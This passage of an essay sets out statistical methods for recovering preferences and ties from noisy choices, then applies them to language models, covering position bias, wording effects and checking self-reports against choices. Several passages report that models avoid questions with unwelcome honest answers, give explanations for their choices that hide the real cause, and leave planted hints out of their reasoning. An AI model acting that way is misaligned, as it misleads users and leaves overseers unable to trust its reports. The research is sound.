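Another remedy is to score each hypothesis by its pass rate minus the pass rate of random choosers, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues did with their headset data, following the economist Reinhard Selten. Universal indifference then scores zero, because random choosers always pass too. The hypothesis of a strict ranking with at most one mistake scores 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 for this agent.

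The observer can also compare probabilities if he specifies how she breaks ties. If her ranking is a, b, c, d, e and she makes a mistake one time in ten, the chance of exactly this record is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9 per cent. If she likes everything equally and chooses by tossing a coin, it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. The first figure is about 40 times the second, but it overstates the case for a strict ranking because the observer picked that ranking out of 120 for its fit. If he had thought all 120 equally likely beforehand, the average chance of the record across them would be 0.05 per cent, about half the chance under coin tossing. On that assumption, these ten choices slightly favour the five-way tie over a strict ranking.

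If the strict ranking is right, a second round of the same ten questions would change that. The ranking fitted to the first round should then predict about nine of her ten new choices, but only about five of a coin tosser's.

### Giving each option a score

Statisticians usually model noisy choices by estimating a score for each option. In the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, the chance that the agent takes i over j is

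P(i over j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the scores. Their ratio gives the odds, as *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains, so an option with a score of 3 beats one with a score of 1 three times in four. Louis Thurstone's older model is a random utility model in which her liking for each option varies along a bell curve centred on its score.

In both models, mistakes are common between options with similar scores and rare between options with very different scores. Choosing e over a is therefore an unlikely mistake, and it affects the fit in ways an observer might not expect.

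When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores depend only on how many times the agent chose each option. She chose a and b three times each, c twice, and d and e once each. So a and b get the same score, even though she chose a over b, and d and e also get the same score as each other. If c's score is set at 1, the scores are about 2.75 for a and b and 0.36 for d and e. Thurstone's model gives b a slightly higher score than a, and e a slightly higher score than d. Large upsets are rarer under the bell curve it uses, so a's loss to e counts more heavily against a.

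| Method | Recovered ranking |
|---|---|
| No mistakes allowed | a ∼ b ∼ c ∼ d ∼ e |
| Fewest mistakes, strict rankings only | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e |
| Bradley-Terry | a ∼ b ≻ c ≻ d ∼ e |
| Thurstone | b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ e ≻ d |

Scores based on one choice per pair deserve little trust, and these differences would matter less with many repetitions. But more data won't help with the tea drinker who orders tea every day out of habit. Both models estimate a very large gap between tea and coffee for this drinker, and the gap grows with every order.

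Equal scores are ambiguous too. Suppose an agent chooses x ten times and y ten times. She may like them equally and choose at random. She may be unable to compare them; *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) counts random-looking choices as rational when incomplete preferences could explain them. Or she may favour x, and the even split may be luck. Someone who chooses x 60 per cent of the time in the long run has a 12 per cent chance of an exactly even split in twenty choices, compared with 18 per cent for someone who chooses each option half the time.

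### Davidson's model of ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for an answer like "either". In 1970 Davidson added one. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) gives his formulas as

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ + δ√(λᵢλⱼ))

P(i ties with j) = δ√(λᵢλⱼ) / (λᵢ + λⱼ + δ√(λᵢλⱼ))

The tie parameter δ is zero or more and controls how common ties are. At zero, the model is Bradley-Terry again. If δ is 1 and both options have the same score λ, the chance of a tie is

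λ / (λ + λ + λ) = 1/3

and each option wins outright a third of the time. If the scores are 4 and 1, the square root is 2, so the chance of a tie falls to 2/7, or 29 per cent. At 100 and 1 it is 9 per cent. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out two attractive properties: a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, and among the comparisons that don't end in a tie, the odds are those of Bradley-Terry.

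A "tie" in this model is an answer on one occasion, not indifference itself. With δ at 1, an agent whose scores for two options are equal still names a single winner two times out of three, and she says "either" more than a quarter of the time when one option's score is four times the other's. Whether she is indifferent has to be judged from the estimated scores. Her "either" could also mean that she can't compare the options. If she has to pick one option every time, the data contain no ties, the best estimate of δ is zero, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

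The extra parameter doesn't guarantee a better fit. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tried Davidson's model on rankings of computer programs and found that it did significantly worse than crude rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side. Davidson and Beaver extended the model to account for the order in which the options appear. This would help with an agent who breaks ties by taking the first option, as long as the observer varies the order.

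### When experimenters assume a tie

So far the danger has been mistaking a tie for a preference. Psychologists made the opposite mistake for half a century, treating a preference as a tie. In a free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, a participant rates some items, chooses between two that she rated about the same, and then rates everything again. Her rating usually goes up for the chosen item and down for the rejected one. Psychologists took this as evidence for cognitive dissonance theory, according to which people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done.

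Children and monkeys can't fill in rating scales, so Egan, Bloom and Santos gave them a simpler version of the experiment in 2007, which they describe in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice* (2010). Participants who seemed to like three items equally chose between two of them, and then between the rejected item and the third. If they liked all three equally and choosing changed nothing, they should have taken the third item half the time. They took it more often, apparently because rejecting an item had made them like it less.

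Chen (2008), in *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance*, objected that such studies assume experimenters can measure preferences with perfect precision. If a monkey takes a over b because of a slight preference that the earlier tests missed, three strict rankings are possible.

| Ranking | Choice between b and c |
|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | b |
| a ≻ c ≻ b | c |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | c |

If the three are equally likely, the monkey takes c two times out of three, so a rate of 67 per cent doesn't require a change of preference. *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) compares the error to misunderstanding the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens one of three doors and most people overlook the information his choice gives about the other two.

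The same objection applies to ratings. Chen and Risen argue in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that two items with equal ratings are rarely liked equally, because ratings are noisy. The choice between them is evidence of which one the participant already liked more, and her second ratings tend to move in that direction. In their experiments, some participants rated or ranked the items twice before choosing, and the apparent effect of the choice was still there. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found the same effect in simulated participants whose true preferences never changed.

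Chen's critique has limits. *When Flexibility Is Stable* summarises a reply by Sagarin and Skowronski that the more random the first choice is, the less information it gives about the monkey's preferences. If the monkey makes a mistake one time in ten in both choices, the expected rate of choosing c drops from 67 to 61 per cent, and if the first choice is a coin toss, the rate is 50 per cent. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that Chen and Risen's general theorem is false, because noisy ratings and fixed preferences don't always produce the apparent change in preference and can even produce the reverse. The result does hold when the two initial ratings are identical, which is when an experimenter is most tempted to assume a tie.

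Egan and colleagues answered with an experiment in which preference couldn't guide the first choice. Four-year-olds picked one of two toys by reaching into a stocking without looking. They then chose between the toy they had left behind and a third toy, still unseen, and 67 per cent took the third. Among children whom the experimenter had told which toy to take, 35 per cent took the third. Monkeys who had only the illusion of a first choice took the new sweet 60 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without that illusion. There were only seven monkeys, and part of the gap between the two groups of children comes from the control group falling below 50 per cent for reasons the experimenters hadn't predicted. Still, Chen's three rankings can't explain a difference that follows a blind choice.

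Holden (2009), in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, used a more direct method, asking participants to compare the items. He found no change in preferences after choices where participants thought one item more attractive, and possibly weak evidence of change where they thought the two equally attractive.

If choosing changes what the agent likes, even slightly and mainly near a tie, her first choice can influence her answer when she is asked again. The agent who took e over a by mistake may then like e a little more and take it again for that reason. The observer can guard against this by leaving time between rounds and repeating all ten pairs, to see whether she sticks to her earlier picks everywhere or only where she had a reason to.

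## Applying the procedures to a language model

A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. An observer can therefore ask it the same question hundreds of times without earlier answers influencing later ones, which he can't do with a person. But many models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, and this can look like indifference.

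### The procedure

Suppose an observer will donate $100 to a town's library or to its park, and lets a model choose. He could proceed as follows.

1. Define the options precisely, and carry out at least some of the choices. "$100 to the library" is better than "help the library", which leaves the model to guess what it is choosing.
2. Present each pair in both orders. Vary the labels too, since a model may favour the letter A rather than first place.
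3. Ask repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. Models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero a model nearly always repeats its likeliest answer, so ten repeats say little more than one.
4. Vary the wording without changing the meaning.
5. Improve each option in turn, and see whether the choice follows.
6. Allow the answer "either", and then "decide later". Keep these results apart from the forced choices, because a new answer can change how often the model gives the old ones.

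### Nine picks in ten

Suppose steps 2 and 3 produce this record.

| | Picks the library | Picks the park |
|---|---|---|
| Library first | 9 | 1 |
| Park first | 1 | 9 |

The model picks the library in 10 conversations out of 20. A fair coin would give the same average, but it would land on the first-listed cause 18 or more times in 20 only about once in 5,000 tries. So the model isn't choosing at random, and the 50 per cent comes from averaging two lopsided results. At least three kinds of agent could produce them:

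- One that likes the two donations equally and uses position to break the tie. This is indifferent selection, with "first on the list" in place of "tea".
- One that can't compare the two causes and uses position to settle the matter.
- One that goes by position whatever the options are. Its record tells the observer nothing about the library and the park, and it might show a strong preference if something made it attend to the content.

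Three more offers, each in both orders, can separate these readings.

| Offer | Tie | Gap | Position overrides content |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 or $1 to the library | $100 | $100 | Whichever comes first |
| $105 to the library or $100 to the park | Library | Whichever comes first | Whichever comes first |
| $100 to the library or $105 to the park | Park | Whichever comes first | Whichever comes first |

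In the first offer, one option is plainly worse. If the model takes the $100 in both orders, it is attending to the content, at least in questions this simple, and the observer can distinguish indifference from a preference by using both of the other offers. If the model takes the improved library in both orders but chooses by position when the observer improves the park instead, it probably already liked the library slightly more.

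Five dollars may also be too little to affect the answer. He can check this by offering the model a choice between $105 and $100 for the same library, and he can try larger improvements. If the model still chooses by position between $200 for the library and $100 for the park, a gap becomes the better explanation.

### Order effects in fitted rankings

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted rankings to the forced choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times in each order, pooled the answers and fitted Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome its own average score and spread.

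In this model, the chance of choosing one outcome over another is 50 per cent exactly when their average scores are equal. Always answering "A", favouring the same position nine to one in both orders, and tossing a coin therefore all support the conclusion that the averages are equal. The ranking represents ties as equal averages and doesn't represent gaps. This matters more because of how the questions were chosen. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. After a first random batch, they concentrated on pairs with close scores and few comparisons, where position is most likely to decide the answer.

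They argue that models express indifference by answering according to position. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Pooling the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and across many models the fitted rankings then predicted new choices much better.

That result is a good reason to pool the orders, but it doesn't show that a model is indifferent. If a model always answers "A", counting its answers in one order as a preference adds an arbitrary claim to the data. An even split should fit better whether the model was indifferent, couldn't compare the outcomes or hadn't attended to them.

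Their example with GPT-4o is more informative:

| Choice | Answer |
|---|---|
| $10,000 or a car | The money in both orders |
| $3,000 or a car | "A" in both orders |
| $1,000 or a car | The car in both orders |

GPT-4o responded to the sums, so position didn't override content here. But the jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too big to establish a tie. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car, and the car over $2,900, in both orders. If it keeps answering "A" for every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, at most one of those sums can be exactly as good as the car. Cettolin and Riedl reasoned the same way about their urns.

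An observer who can read a model's probabilities for "A" and "B" doesn't need to sample its answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses such probabilities to test a continuity condition. If a model prefers a to b and b to c, a gradual path from a to c should include an option that the model is equally likely to choose over b or reject for b. A single crossing point would be consistent with a tie, while a long stretch of nearly even probabilities would look more like a gap or a failure to register small differences.

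Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more complete preferences, but they measure completeness by how decisively a model chooses. An agent that likes everything equally has complete preferences but doesn't choose decisively, so the measure shows only that larger models have fewer ties, fewer gaps or firmer habits. The rarity of cycles is better evidence of a stable ranking. Cycles made up less than 1 per cent of the triples sampled from the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for an agent that tosses a coin for every pair.

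### How strong the pull of position is

In more recent tests, models choose between tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests reported in Anthropic's system cards (safety and capability reports) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. The tests cover only Claude models and five features of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

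Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten developers and made each model start on the task it had picked. In one experiment the model chose which of two questions to answer, and in another it chose between two pieces of professional work. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term, α, for position:

log odds of picking the first option = score of first − score of second + α

For the model with the library and the park, the two scores are equal and α is the logarithm of 9. The next table shows the chance of picking the first of two options with equal scores for each estimate of α.

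| Model | Questions | Professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| GPT 5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favour the second option in one experiment and the first in the other. An observer therefore can't measure a model's position habit once and correct for it everywhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that the habit tends to be stronger for professional work because the descriptions are longer. If so, when an observer includes a plainly worse option as a check, its description should be as long as those in the real question. Otherwise the model may pass the check and still choose by position on the real question.

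The extra term treats position as a constant push, which always affects choices most when the scores are close. If the library's score rose until the model picked it 92 per cent of the time when it came second, the model would pick it 99.9 per cent of the time when it came first, and the 80-point difference between the two orders would shrink to 8. Finding that position matters only in close pairs therefore doesn't show that it only breaks ties.

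Models that reason at length before answering, often called thinking models, are less influenced by position. In the experiment with questions, the average size of α corresponds to a split of about 63 to 37 for models that can reason first, and 79 to 21 for the others. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) calls thinking models almost immune to position bias, but its tests used multiple-choice questions and tasks with several documents. Reasoning can usually find the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but a choice between two equally good tasks has no right answer. If models use position to break ties, some position effect should therefore remain in preference questions.

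The same point affects how we read cycles. Wang and colleagues randomised which option came first, so a model that breaks ties by position would produce cycles among tied tasks. They found fewer cycles in more capable models, but for professional work the trend became weak and statistically insignificant once they excluded models with strong position habits. They still prefer the full results because they regard a model with cycles as incoherent whatever the cause. This judgment seems hasty, because cycles that come from breaking ties by position are compatible with weak consistency and help the observer find the ties.

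### Changing the wording

Position is only one of the features of a question that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the words it stood for. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

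Khan and colleagues also asked the models to judge pairs of cover letters written to reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a careers coach, although these roles shouldn't call for different views of a good letter.

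Mazeika and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages and with typing errors, new phrasings and new labels, and the fitted scores correlated strongly across all of these variations. But a correlation over a wide range of outcomes depends mainly on outcomes whose scores are far apart. A model may rank an asteroid impact below a kayak in every wording and still change the order of the kayak and the horse from one wording to another. High correlations are therefore good evidence for the broad order, but they don't reliably show which neighbouring outcomes are tied.

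A model may also have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presented models with pairs in both orders, using several wordings and random names. The pairs included jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Several orderings predicted the choices better than a single one. Multiple orderings can also cause a false tie. If a model ranks the library first under one wording and the park first under another, its pooled choices can split 50 per cent each way although it is never indifferent. The observer should therefore compare the results by wording as well as by position before pooling them.

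### When a model may answer "either"

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues suspected that forced choices had produced such findings. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, two countries at a time, once on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way and once on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale but answered "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

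A small lean can become a shocking exchange rate through the way that Mazeika and colleagues calculate it. For each country they fit

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. Suppose a is 0.1, so that the model barely responds to numbers, and every outcome has a spread of 1. A rate of ten to one then needs a difference in b of only 0.23. With that difference, the model would choose one life in Japan over one in the United States about 56 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues' curves fit their data closely, but the rate still depends as much on how strongly a model responds to numbers as on which country it favours.

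A "No preference" answer doesn't prove a tie either, because it may be a trained response to a sensitive question. The observer can test this by improving one option, for example by offering one life in Japan or five in the United States, with "No preference" still available. An agent that values the lives equally and prefers more lives to fewer would choose the five. If the model still answers "No preference", the answer doesn't express a tie in that sense.

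In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing an option. When the models compared abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, these two answers made up 48 to 100 per cent of their responses. People used such answers far less in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment. The difference is partly due to the questions, since "it depends" is a sensible reply to "privacy or truthfulness?" but a less natural one to a choice between two gambles.

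Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70 per cent of the time, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends". This might mean that one model has ties in its preferences and the other has gaps, or only that they default to different non-committal answers. The observer could test this by offering each model a choice between two identical options, as Nielsen and Rigotti did with gambles. A model that answers "Depends" to such a choice isn't using the word to report a gap.

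Mahajan and colleagues left both answers out when they ranked the values, because so many ties would have made the rankings hard to compare. Those answers are among the most useful in the data for an observer who wants to mark the ties.

### Finding a bonus

A model can't spend the money in a question that begins "You receive $3,000". A bonus for a model has to affect its choices, and preferably be something the observer can deliver. The observer could donate more to the chosen cause, shorten a dull task or add an agreed feature to the option. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) attached costs and rewards to a model's choices in a virtual environment in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*.

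The first check is the same as for a person, except that the observer offers the option with and without the bonus in both orders. He can't assume that a bonus for one option is also a bonus for another. Wang and colleagues let models choose between a task and a version twice as long. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Among thinking models, the more capable ones were more likely to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks and the longer version of creative ones. Pairing a task with "fewer items" may therefore make sorting more attractive but writing metaphors less so.

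Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closest to a systematic test of improvements. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and used GPT-5.5 to check the ranking. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order, at temperature zero. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

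| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models' values are less coherent than earlier work suggested, and that reasoning matters more than size. But the pass rate alone can be misleadingly high or low. A model that always answers "A" would choose every version half the time and pass every comparison. Their separate test would detect this, because the model would be right only half the time when comparing versions of the same outcome with each other.

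The opposite error is to treat every failure as incoherence. Suppose a model chooses an outcome over some statement, then chooses the statement over an improved version of the outcome, although it prefers the improved version to the original. The flat hunter could choose in the same way, because she can't compare the quiet flat with the bright one. Some of the model's failures may also be arbitrary choices between options it can't compare, and allowing it to answer "either" in the same comparisons would help to show how many.

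Even a bonus that passes these checks may not motivate a model in any other sense. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models. The rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was the best. For half the texts, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked high, and for the other half, an outcome it ranked low.

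Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the texts written for the high-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models to try hard improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they could have done better work.

The small-bonus test can still work despite this result, since it requires only that a bonus changes choices. A person may also prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it. But the result weakens the claim that the model wants a highly ranked outcome and would work for it. It also gives a reason to use bonuses that are part of the task, like fewer words to sort, instead of a promise about distant events that the model may have no reason to believe.

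### Deciding later

None of these experiments let a model postpone its choice. "Depends" comes closest, but a model that answers this way doesn't keep both options open for a later choice. Danan's test assumes that the person who waits will be the one who chooses, and that she will know more about her preferences by then. Whether a model's postponement means anything similar depends on what happens between postponing and choosing.

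- In the same conversation, the model might choose now or after reading a report on the library and the park. Waiting can bring new information or more time to reason, so it can have the same point as it has for the flat hunter.
- In a new conversation with notes from the first one, the later choice can build on the earlier reasoning. The observer should tell the model what the notes will contain, since they are all that connects the two occasions.
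- In a new conversation without notes or new information, the same model answers the same question from the beginning. Postponing only produces another draw from the same set of possible answers, so it resembles handing the choice to someone else.

In the third case, if the model gives something up to wait, that can't show that it expects to resolve a gap in its ranking, unless it has misunderstood the arrangement. The model might prefer to leave the decision to another conversation, as a person might prefer to delegate.

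Where waiting makes sense, the observer should first confirm that the model wants some small gain, then attach that gain to choosing now, as Danan did. He should also offer "decide later" when the choice is between $100 and $1 for the library, because some people postponed even when only one headset was available, and a model with a habit of cautious answers could easily do the same.

### Preference, persona or habit

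Suppose a model passes every check and consistently picks some tasks over others. Its choices may express a preference, but they may also come from the persona of a helpful assistant that developers train it to play, or from a habit of answering certain questions in certain ways.

The best evidence that a model has preferences of its own is that some of its choices don't serve any obvious aim of training. Wang and colleagues let models write freely, then used another model to turn that writing into questions that would call for similar writing. When they mixed these with real questions from Quora, nearly every model ranked the generated questions highest. Developers have little reason to train a model to have this taste, or an aversion to tedious work that customers will pay for.

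The persona better explains other results. In the same study, models preferred questions where they could be very helpful and avoided those where an answer might cause harm, which is what developers train assistants to do. Wang and colleagues also can't tell how many of the other preferences come from training as an assistant, because they had no versions without that training to compare. The preference for certain questions could belong to the persona too, since a character that writes reflective essays when left alone will naturally pick questions that call for them.

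The persona a model adopts can determine the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted a ranking to each. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A ranking recovered from a model in its usual role is therefore the ranking of that role. An observer can learn how far it extends to other roles by repeating the procedure with other instructions.

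The strongest results for the habit reading are the position effects, the changes with format and the finding that preferred outcomes did not improve the models' work. Training may also encourage models to pick one option over the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the human judgements used to align AI systems generally come from forced choices, with no way to call two answers incomparable. Such data contains few examples of declining to rank.

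A preference can be real even if it came from training, since people also get their tastes from upbringing and habit. It matters more whether the ranking holds up when the observer changes the wording, the role and the stakes. An observer who only wants to forecast which tasks a model will take in its usual role can use the ranking whichever interpretation is right. To act in the model's interest, he also needs weak consistency, and a habit of answering "A" gives him no reason to assume it.

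## Checking a recovered ranking against a model's own reports

Suppose the model chose by position when the library and the park would each get $100, and still did so when the observer added $5 to either donation. It may be unable to compare the two causes, or $5 may be too little to affect its answer. The observer could ask the model how the two causes compare. A forced choice has only two possible outcomes, but a report can distinguish "I prefer the library" from "I like them equally" and "I can't compare them".

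Savage disliked asking even people introspective questions of this kind. A language model's answers call for extra caution because its training text contains many human statements about preferences. It can therefore give any of the three answers fluently, whether or not the answer is related to how it chooses.

### What reports can add to choices

The economist Bernheim studies how to judge whether a policy makes people better off when their choices are inconsistent. He argues for using people's reports to support evidence from their choices, but not to replace it. He starts from choices because a person who chooses is trying to select what is best for her, which is also what a policymaker wants to do on her behalf, whereas a person who answers a survey is selecting words. In his example, a woman at a party says truthfully that she would be happier drinking wine, but she takes a soda because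 she has to drive home, which her answer about happiness didn't take into account.

Bernheim finds reports most useful where choices are missing or mistaken. Nobody makes choices that noticeably change the risk of an oil spill, and people may choose a distant home because they misjudge how a long commute will feel. Here he uses reports to predict what people would choose if they could, or if they understood the consequences. He can use answers about both "happiness" and "life satisfaction" as predictors and see how well they predict, so he doesn't have to decide which is the right thing to ask about.

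The same approach suits some outcomes in language models' fitted rankings. No experimenter can offer a model a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, so an observer might use the model's reports in place of the missing choice, provided that they have predicted its choices in cases the observer can check.

Bernheim also thinks that economists will probably have to rely on people's reports to learn which features of a situation they care about. Such reports are less demanding than reports of how much they care. An observer could ask the model whether it matters which cause comes first on the list. If the answer is no, the observer has some reason to treat the order as part of how the question is presented rather than as part of the options.

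People don't always report accurately, though. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but many rated their past happiness that low. Bernheim and Andreoni also asked one group how happy they would feel after a bad event, and another group how they would answer a question about their happiness after it. The second group gave higher numbers, apparently because people know that they hesitate to admit sadness. An observer could test a model the same way, by asking it in some conversations what it prefers and in others what it would say if a user asked.

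### A protocol for asking

To check a recovered ranking, the observer could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the recovered ranking before asking for any reports, and mark the pairs it leaves open. Otherwise he may settle doubtful pairs in favour of the reports and then count them as agreement.
2. Ask for each report in a new conversation that doesn't show any past choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited* that a model often tries to stay consistent with its earlier answers in the same chat.
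3. Describe the options exactly as in the choices, in both orders. Allow the answers "prefer A", "prefer B", "equal" and "can't compare", and explain the difference between the last two.
4. In further conversations, ask the model what it would choose if either option came with a bonus.
5. Make those offers, and compare its choices with its predictions.

The last two steps turn a report into something that choices can contradict.

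| Report | If A gets a small bonus | If B gets a small bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | A | A, if the bonus is small enough |
| Equal | A | B |
| Can't compare | Possibly still B | Possibly still A |

If a model reports a tie between the library and the park but predicts that it would still choose the library when the park gets more money, its two answers are inconsistent. If it predicts a switch to the park but then still chooses the library, either the report or the prediction was wrong, or the extra money didn't make the park a better option for the model.

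The observer could learn how the model responds to a bonus just by offering one. He asks it to predict its response because the accuracy of its predictions shows him how far he can trust its other answers. If the predictions are accurate across many pairs, he has some reason to believe the model when it answers "can't compare" about a pair he can't test.

### One hundred pairs

Suppose an observer has recovered a ranking that covers 100 pairs, with 30 ties and 70 strict preferences, and then asks the model about each pair. For simplicity, assume that the model never answers "can't compare" and never reports a preference opposite to its choices.

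| | Reports a tie | Reports a preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices show a tie | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Choices show a preference | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The reports match the choices on 84 pairs. If the model gave its 34 reports of a tie to pairs at random, the reports and choices would both show a tie in 0.30 × 0.34 = 10.2 per cent of cases and a preference in 0.70 × 0.66 = 46.2 per cent, so they would still agree 56.4 per cent of the time.

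Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), or about 0.63. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A model that reported the right preference for all 70 strict pairs and also claimed a preference for every tied pair would agree with the ranking 70 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

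The calculation doesn't measure whether the reported preferences are in the right direction. Suppose the observer counts the two directions as separate answers, and the preferences in both the ranking and the reports are split evenly between the first option and the second. Chance agreement then falls to 33.3 per cent and kappa rises to 0.76. An observer who mainly wants to check his ties should use the lower kappa.

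In six of the 16 mismatched pairs, only the report shows a preference. The model may have a real preference worth less than the smallest bonus he tried, so he should try a smaller one. In the other ten, only the choices show a preference, which he probably inferred from a refused bonus. That inference assumed that the model could compare the options. If the model had been allowed to answer "can't compare" and had done so for some of these ten pairs, that answer would explain the refusal better than his ranking does. He could then improve each option in turn and see whether the model ignores both improvements.

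If the conflict remains, the observer can leave the disputed pair unranked. Bernheim does something similar when a person will accept $3 for an object in one sound decision and $5 in another. He concludes only that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her.

### Why agreement can be misleading

A kappa of 0.63 might only mean that the model's choices and reports both follow common opinion. If most of its training text treats curing a disease as more important than repainting a fence, it will probably choose the cure and report preferring it, and a different model could have guessed both answers. The observer should ask several other models to predict the first model's preferences. If their guesses reach a kappa of 0.60, the model's own reports add very little.

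Much of what a model reports about itself seems to be shared by other models. Huang and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Wang and colleagues, found that different models' stated values agreed almost perfectly, far more than people's do, although the models often behaved differently from what they stated. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' self-descriptions with predictions based on other models' behaviour, and concludes that the descriptions are generic. More capable models were no better at describing how they would behave across different contexts.

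A model's choices and reports can also agree because a tendency to please the user affects both, which has little to do with the options. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such a question scored 310 Elo points lower, so it would lose to an otherwise similar question about six times in seven. To check for this effect, the observer could tell the model in some conversations that the user loves libraries and in others that the user loves parks. If the model's reports change to match the user, they aren't evidence of a stable preference.

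Developers may also train a model to deny having preferences. In a 2023 paper on self-reports, Perez and Long note that human evaluators may reward or discourage a model's claims about its inner states. A model trained to deny preferences might report a tie for all 100 pairs. Its reports would match the recovered ranking on 30 of them, with a kappa of 0. If it also reports a tie between $100 and $1 for the library but always chooses the $100, it is following a general policy of denying preferences.

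The reasons a model gives for its choices can also be wrong. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether people put attractiveness before money when choosing a partner, and it answered yes. When it played a man called Peter, it picked the more attractive woman over the one who earned more, but when it played a woman called Kate in the same circumstances, it picked the man who earned more. When the researchers asked why, GPT-4.1 said that Kate would value compatibility. It didn't mention her sex, which was the detail they had changed.

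*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, compares such explanations with experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused their choices. The overview also describes tests in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a question, but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. An observer should therefore ask which option a model prefers and give much less weight to its explanation of why.

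Disagreement is no easier to interpret. The choices may be habits, the reports may be false, or the model may have understood the two questions differently, as the woman with the soda did. Bernheim doubts that people have a complete set of preferences that they consult when needed. He thinks they weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer, and may weigh them differently each time. On this view, a choice and a report can conflict without either being a mistake about an underlying fact.

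### Comparing statements with choices

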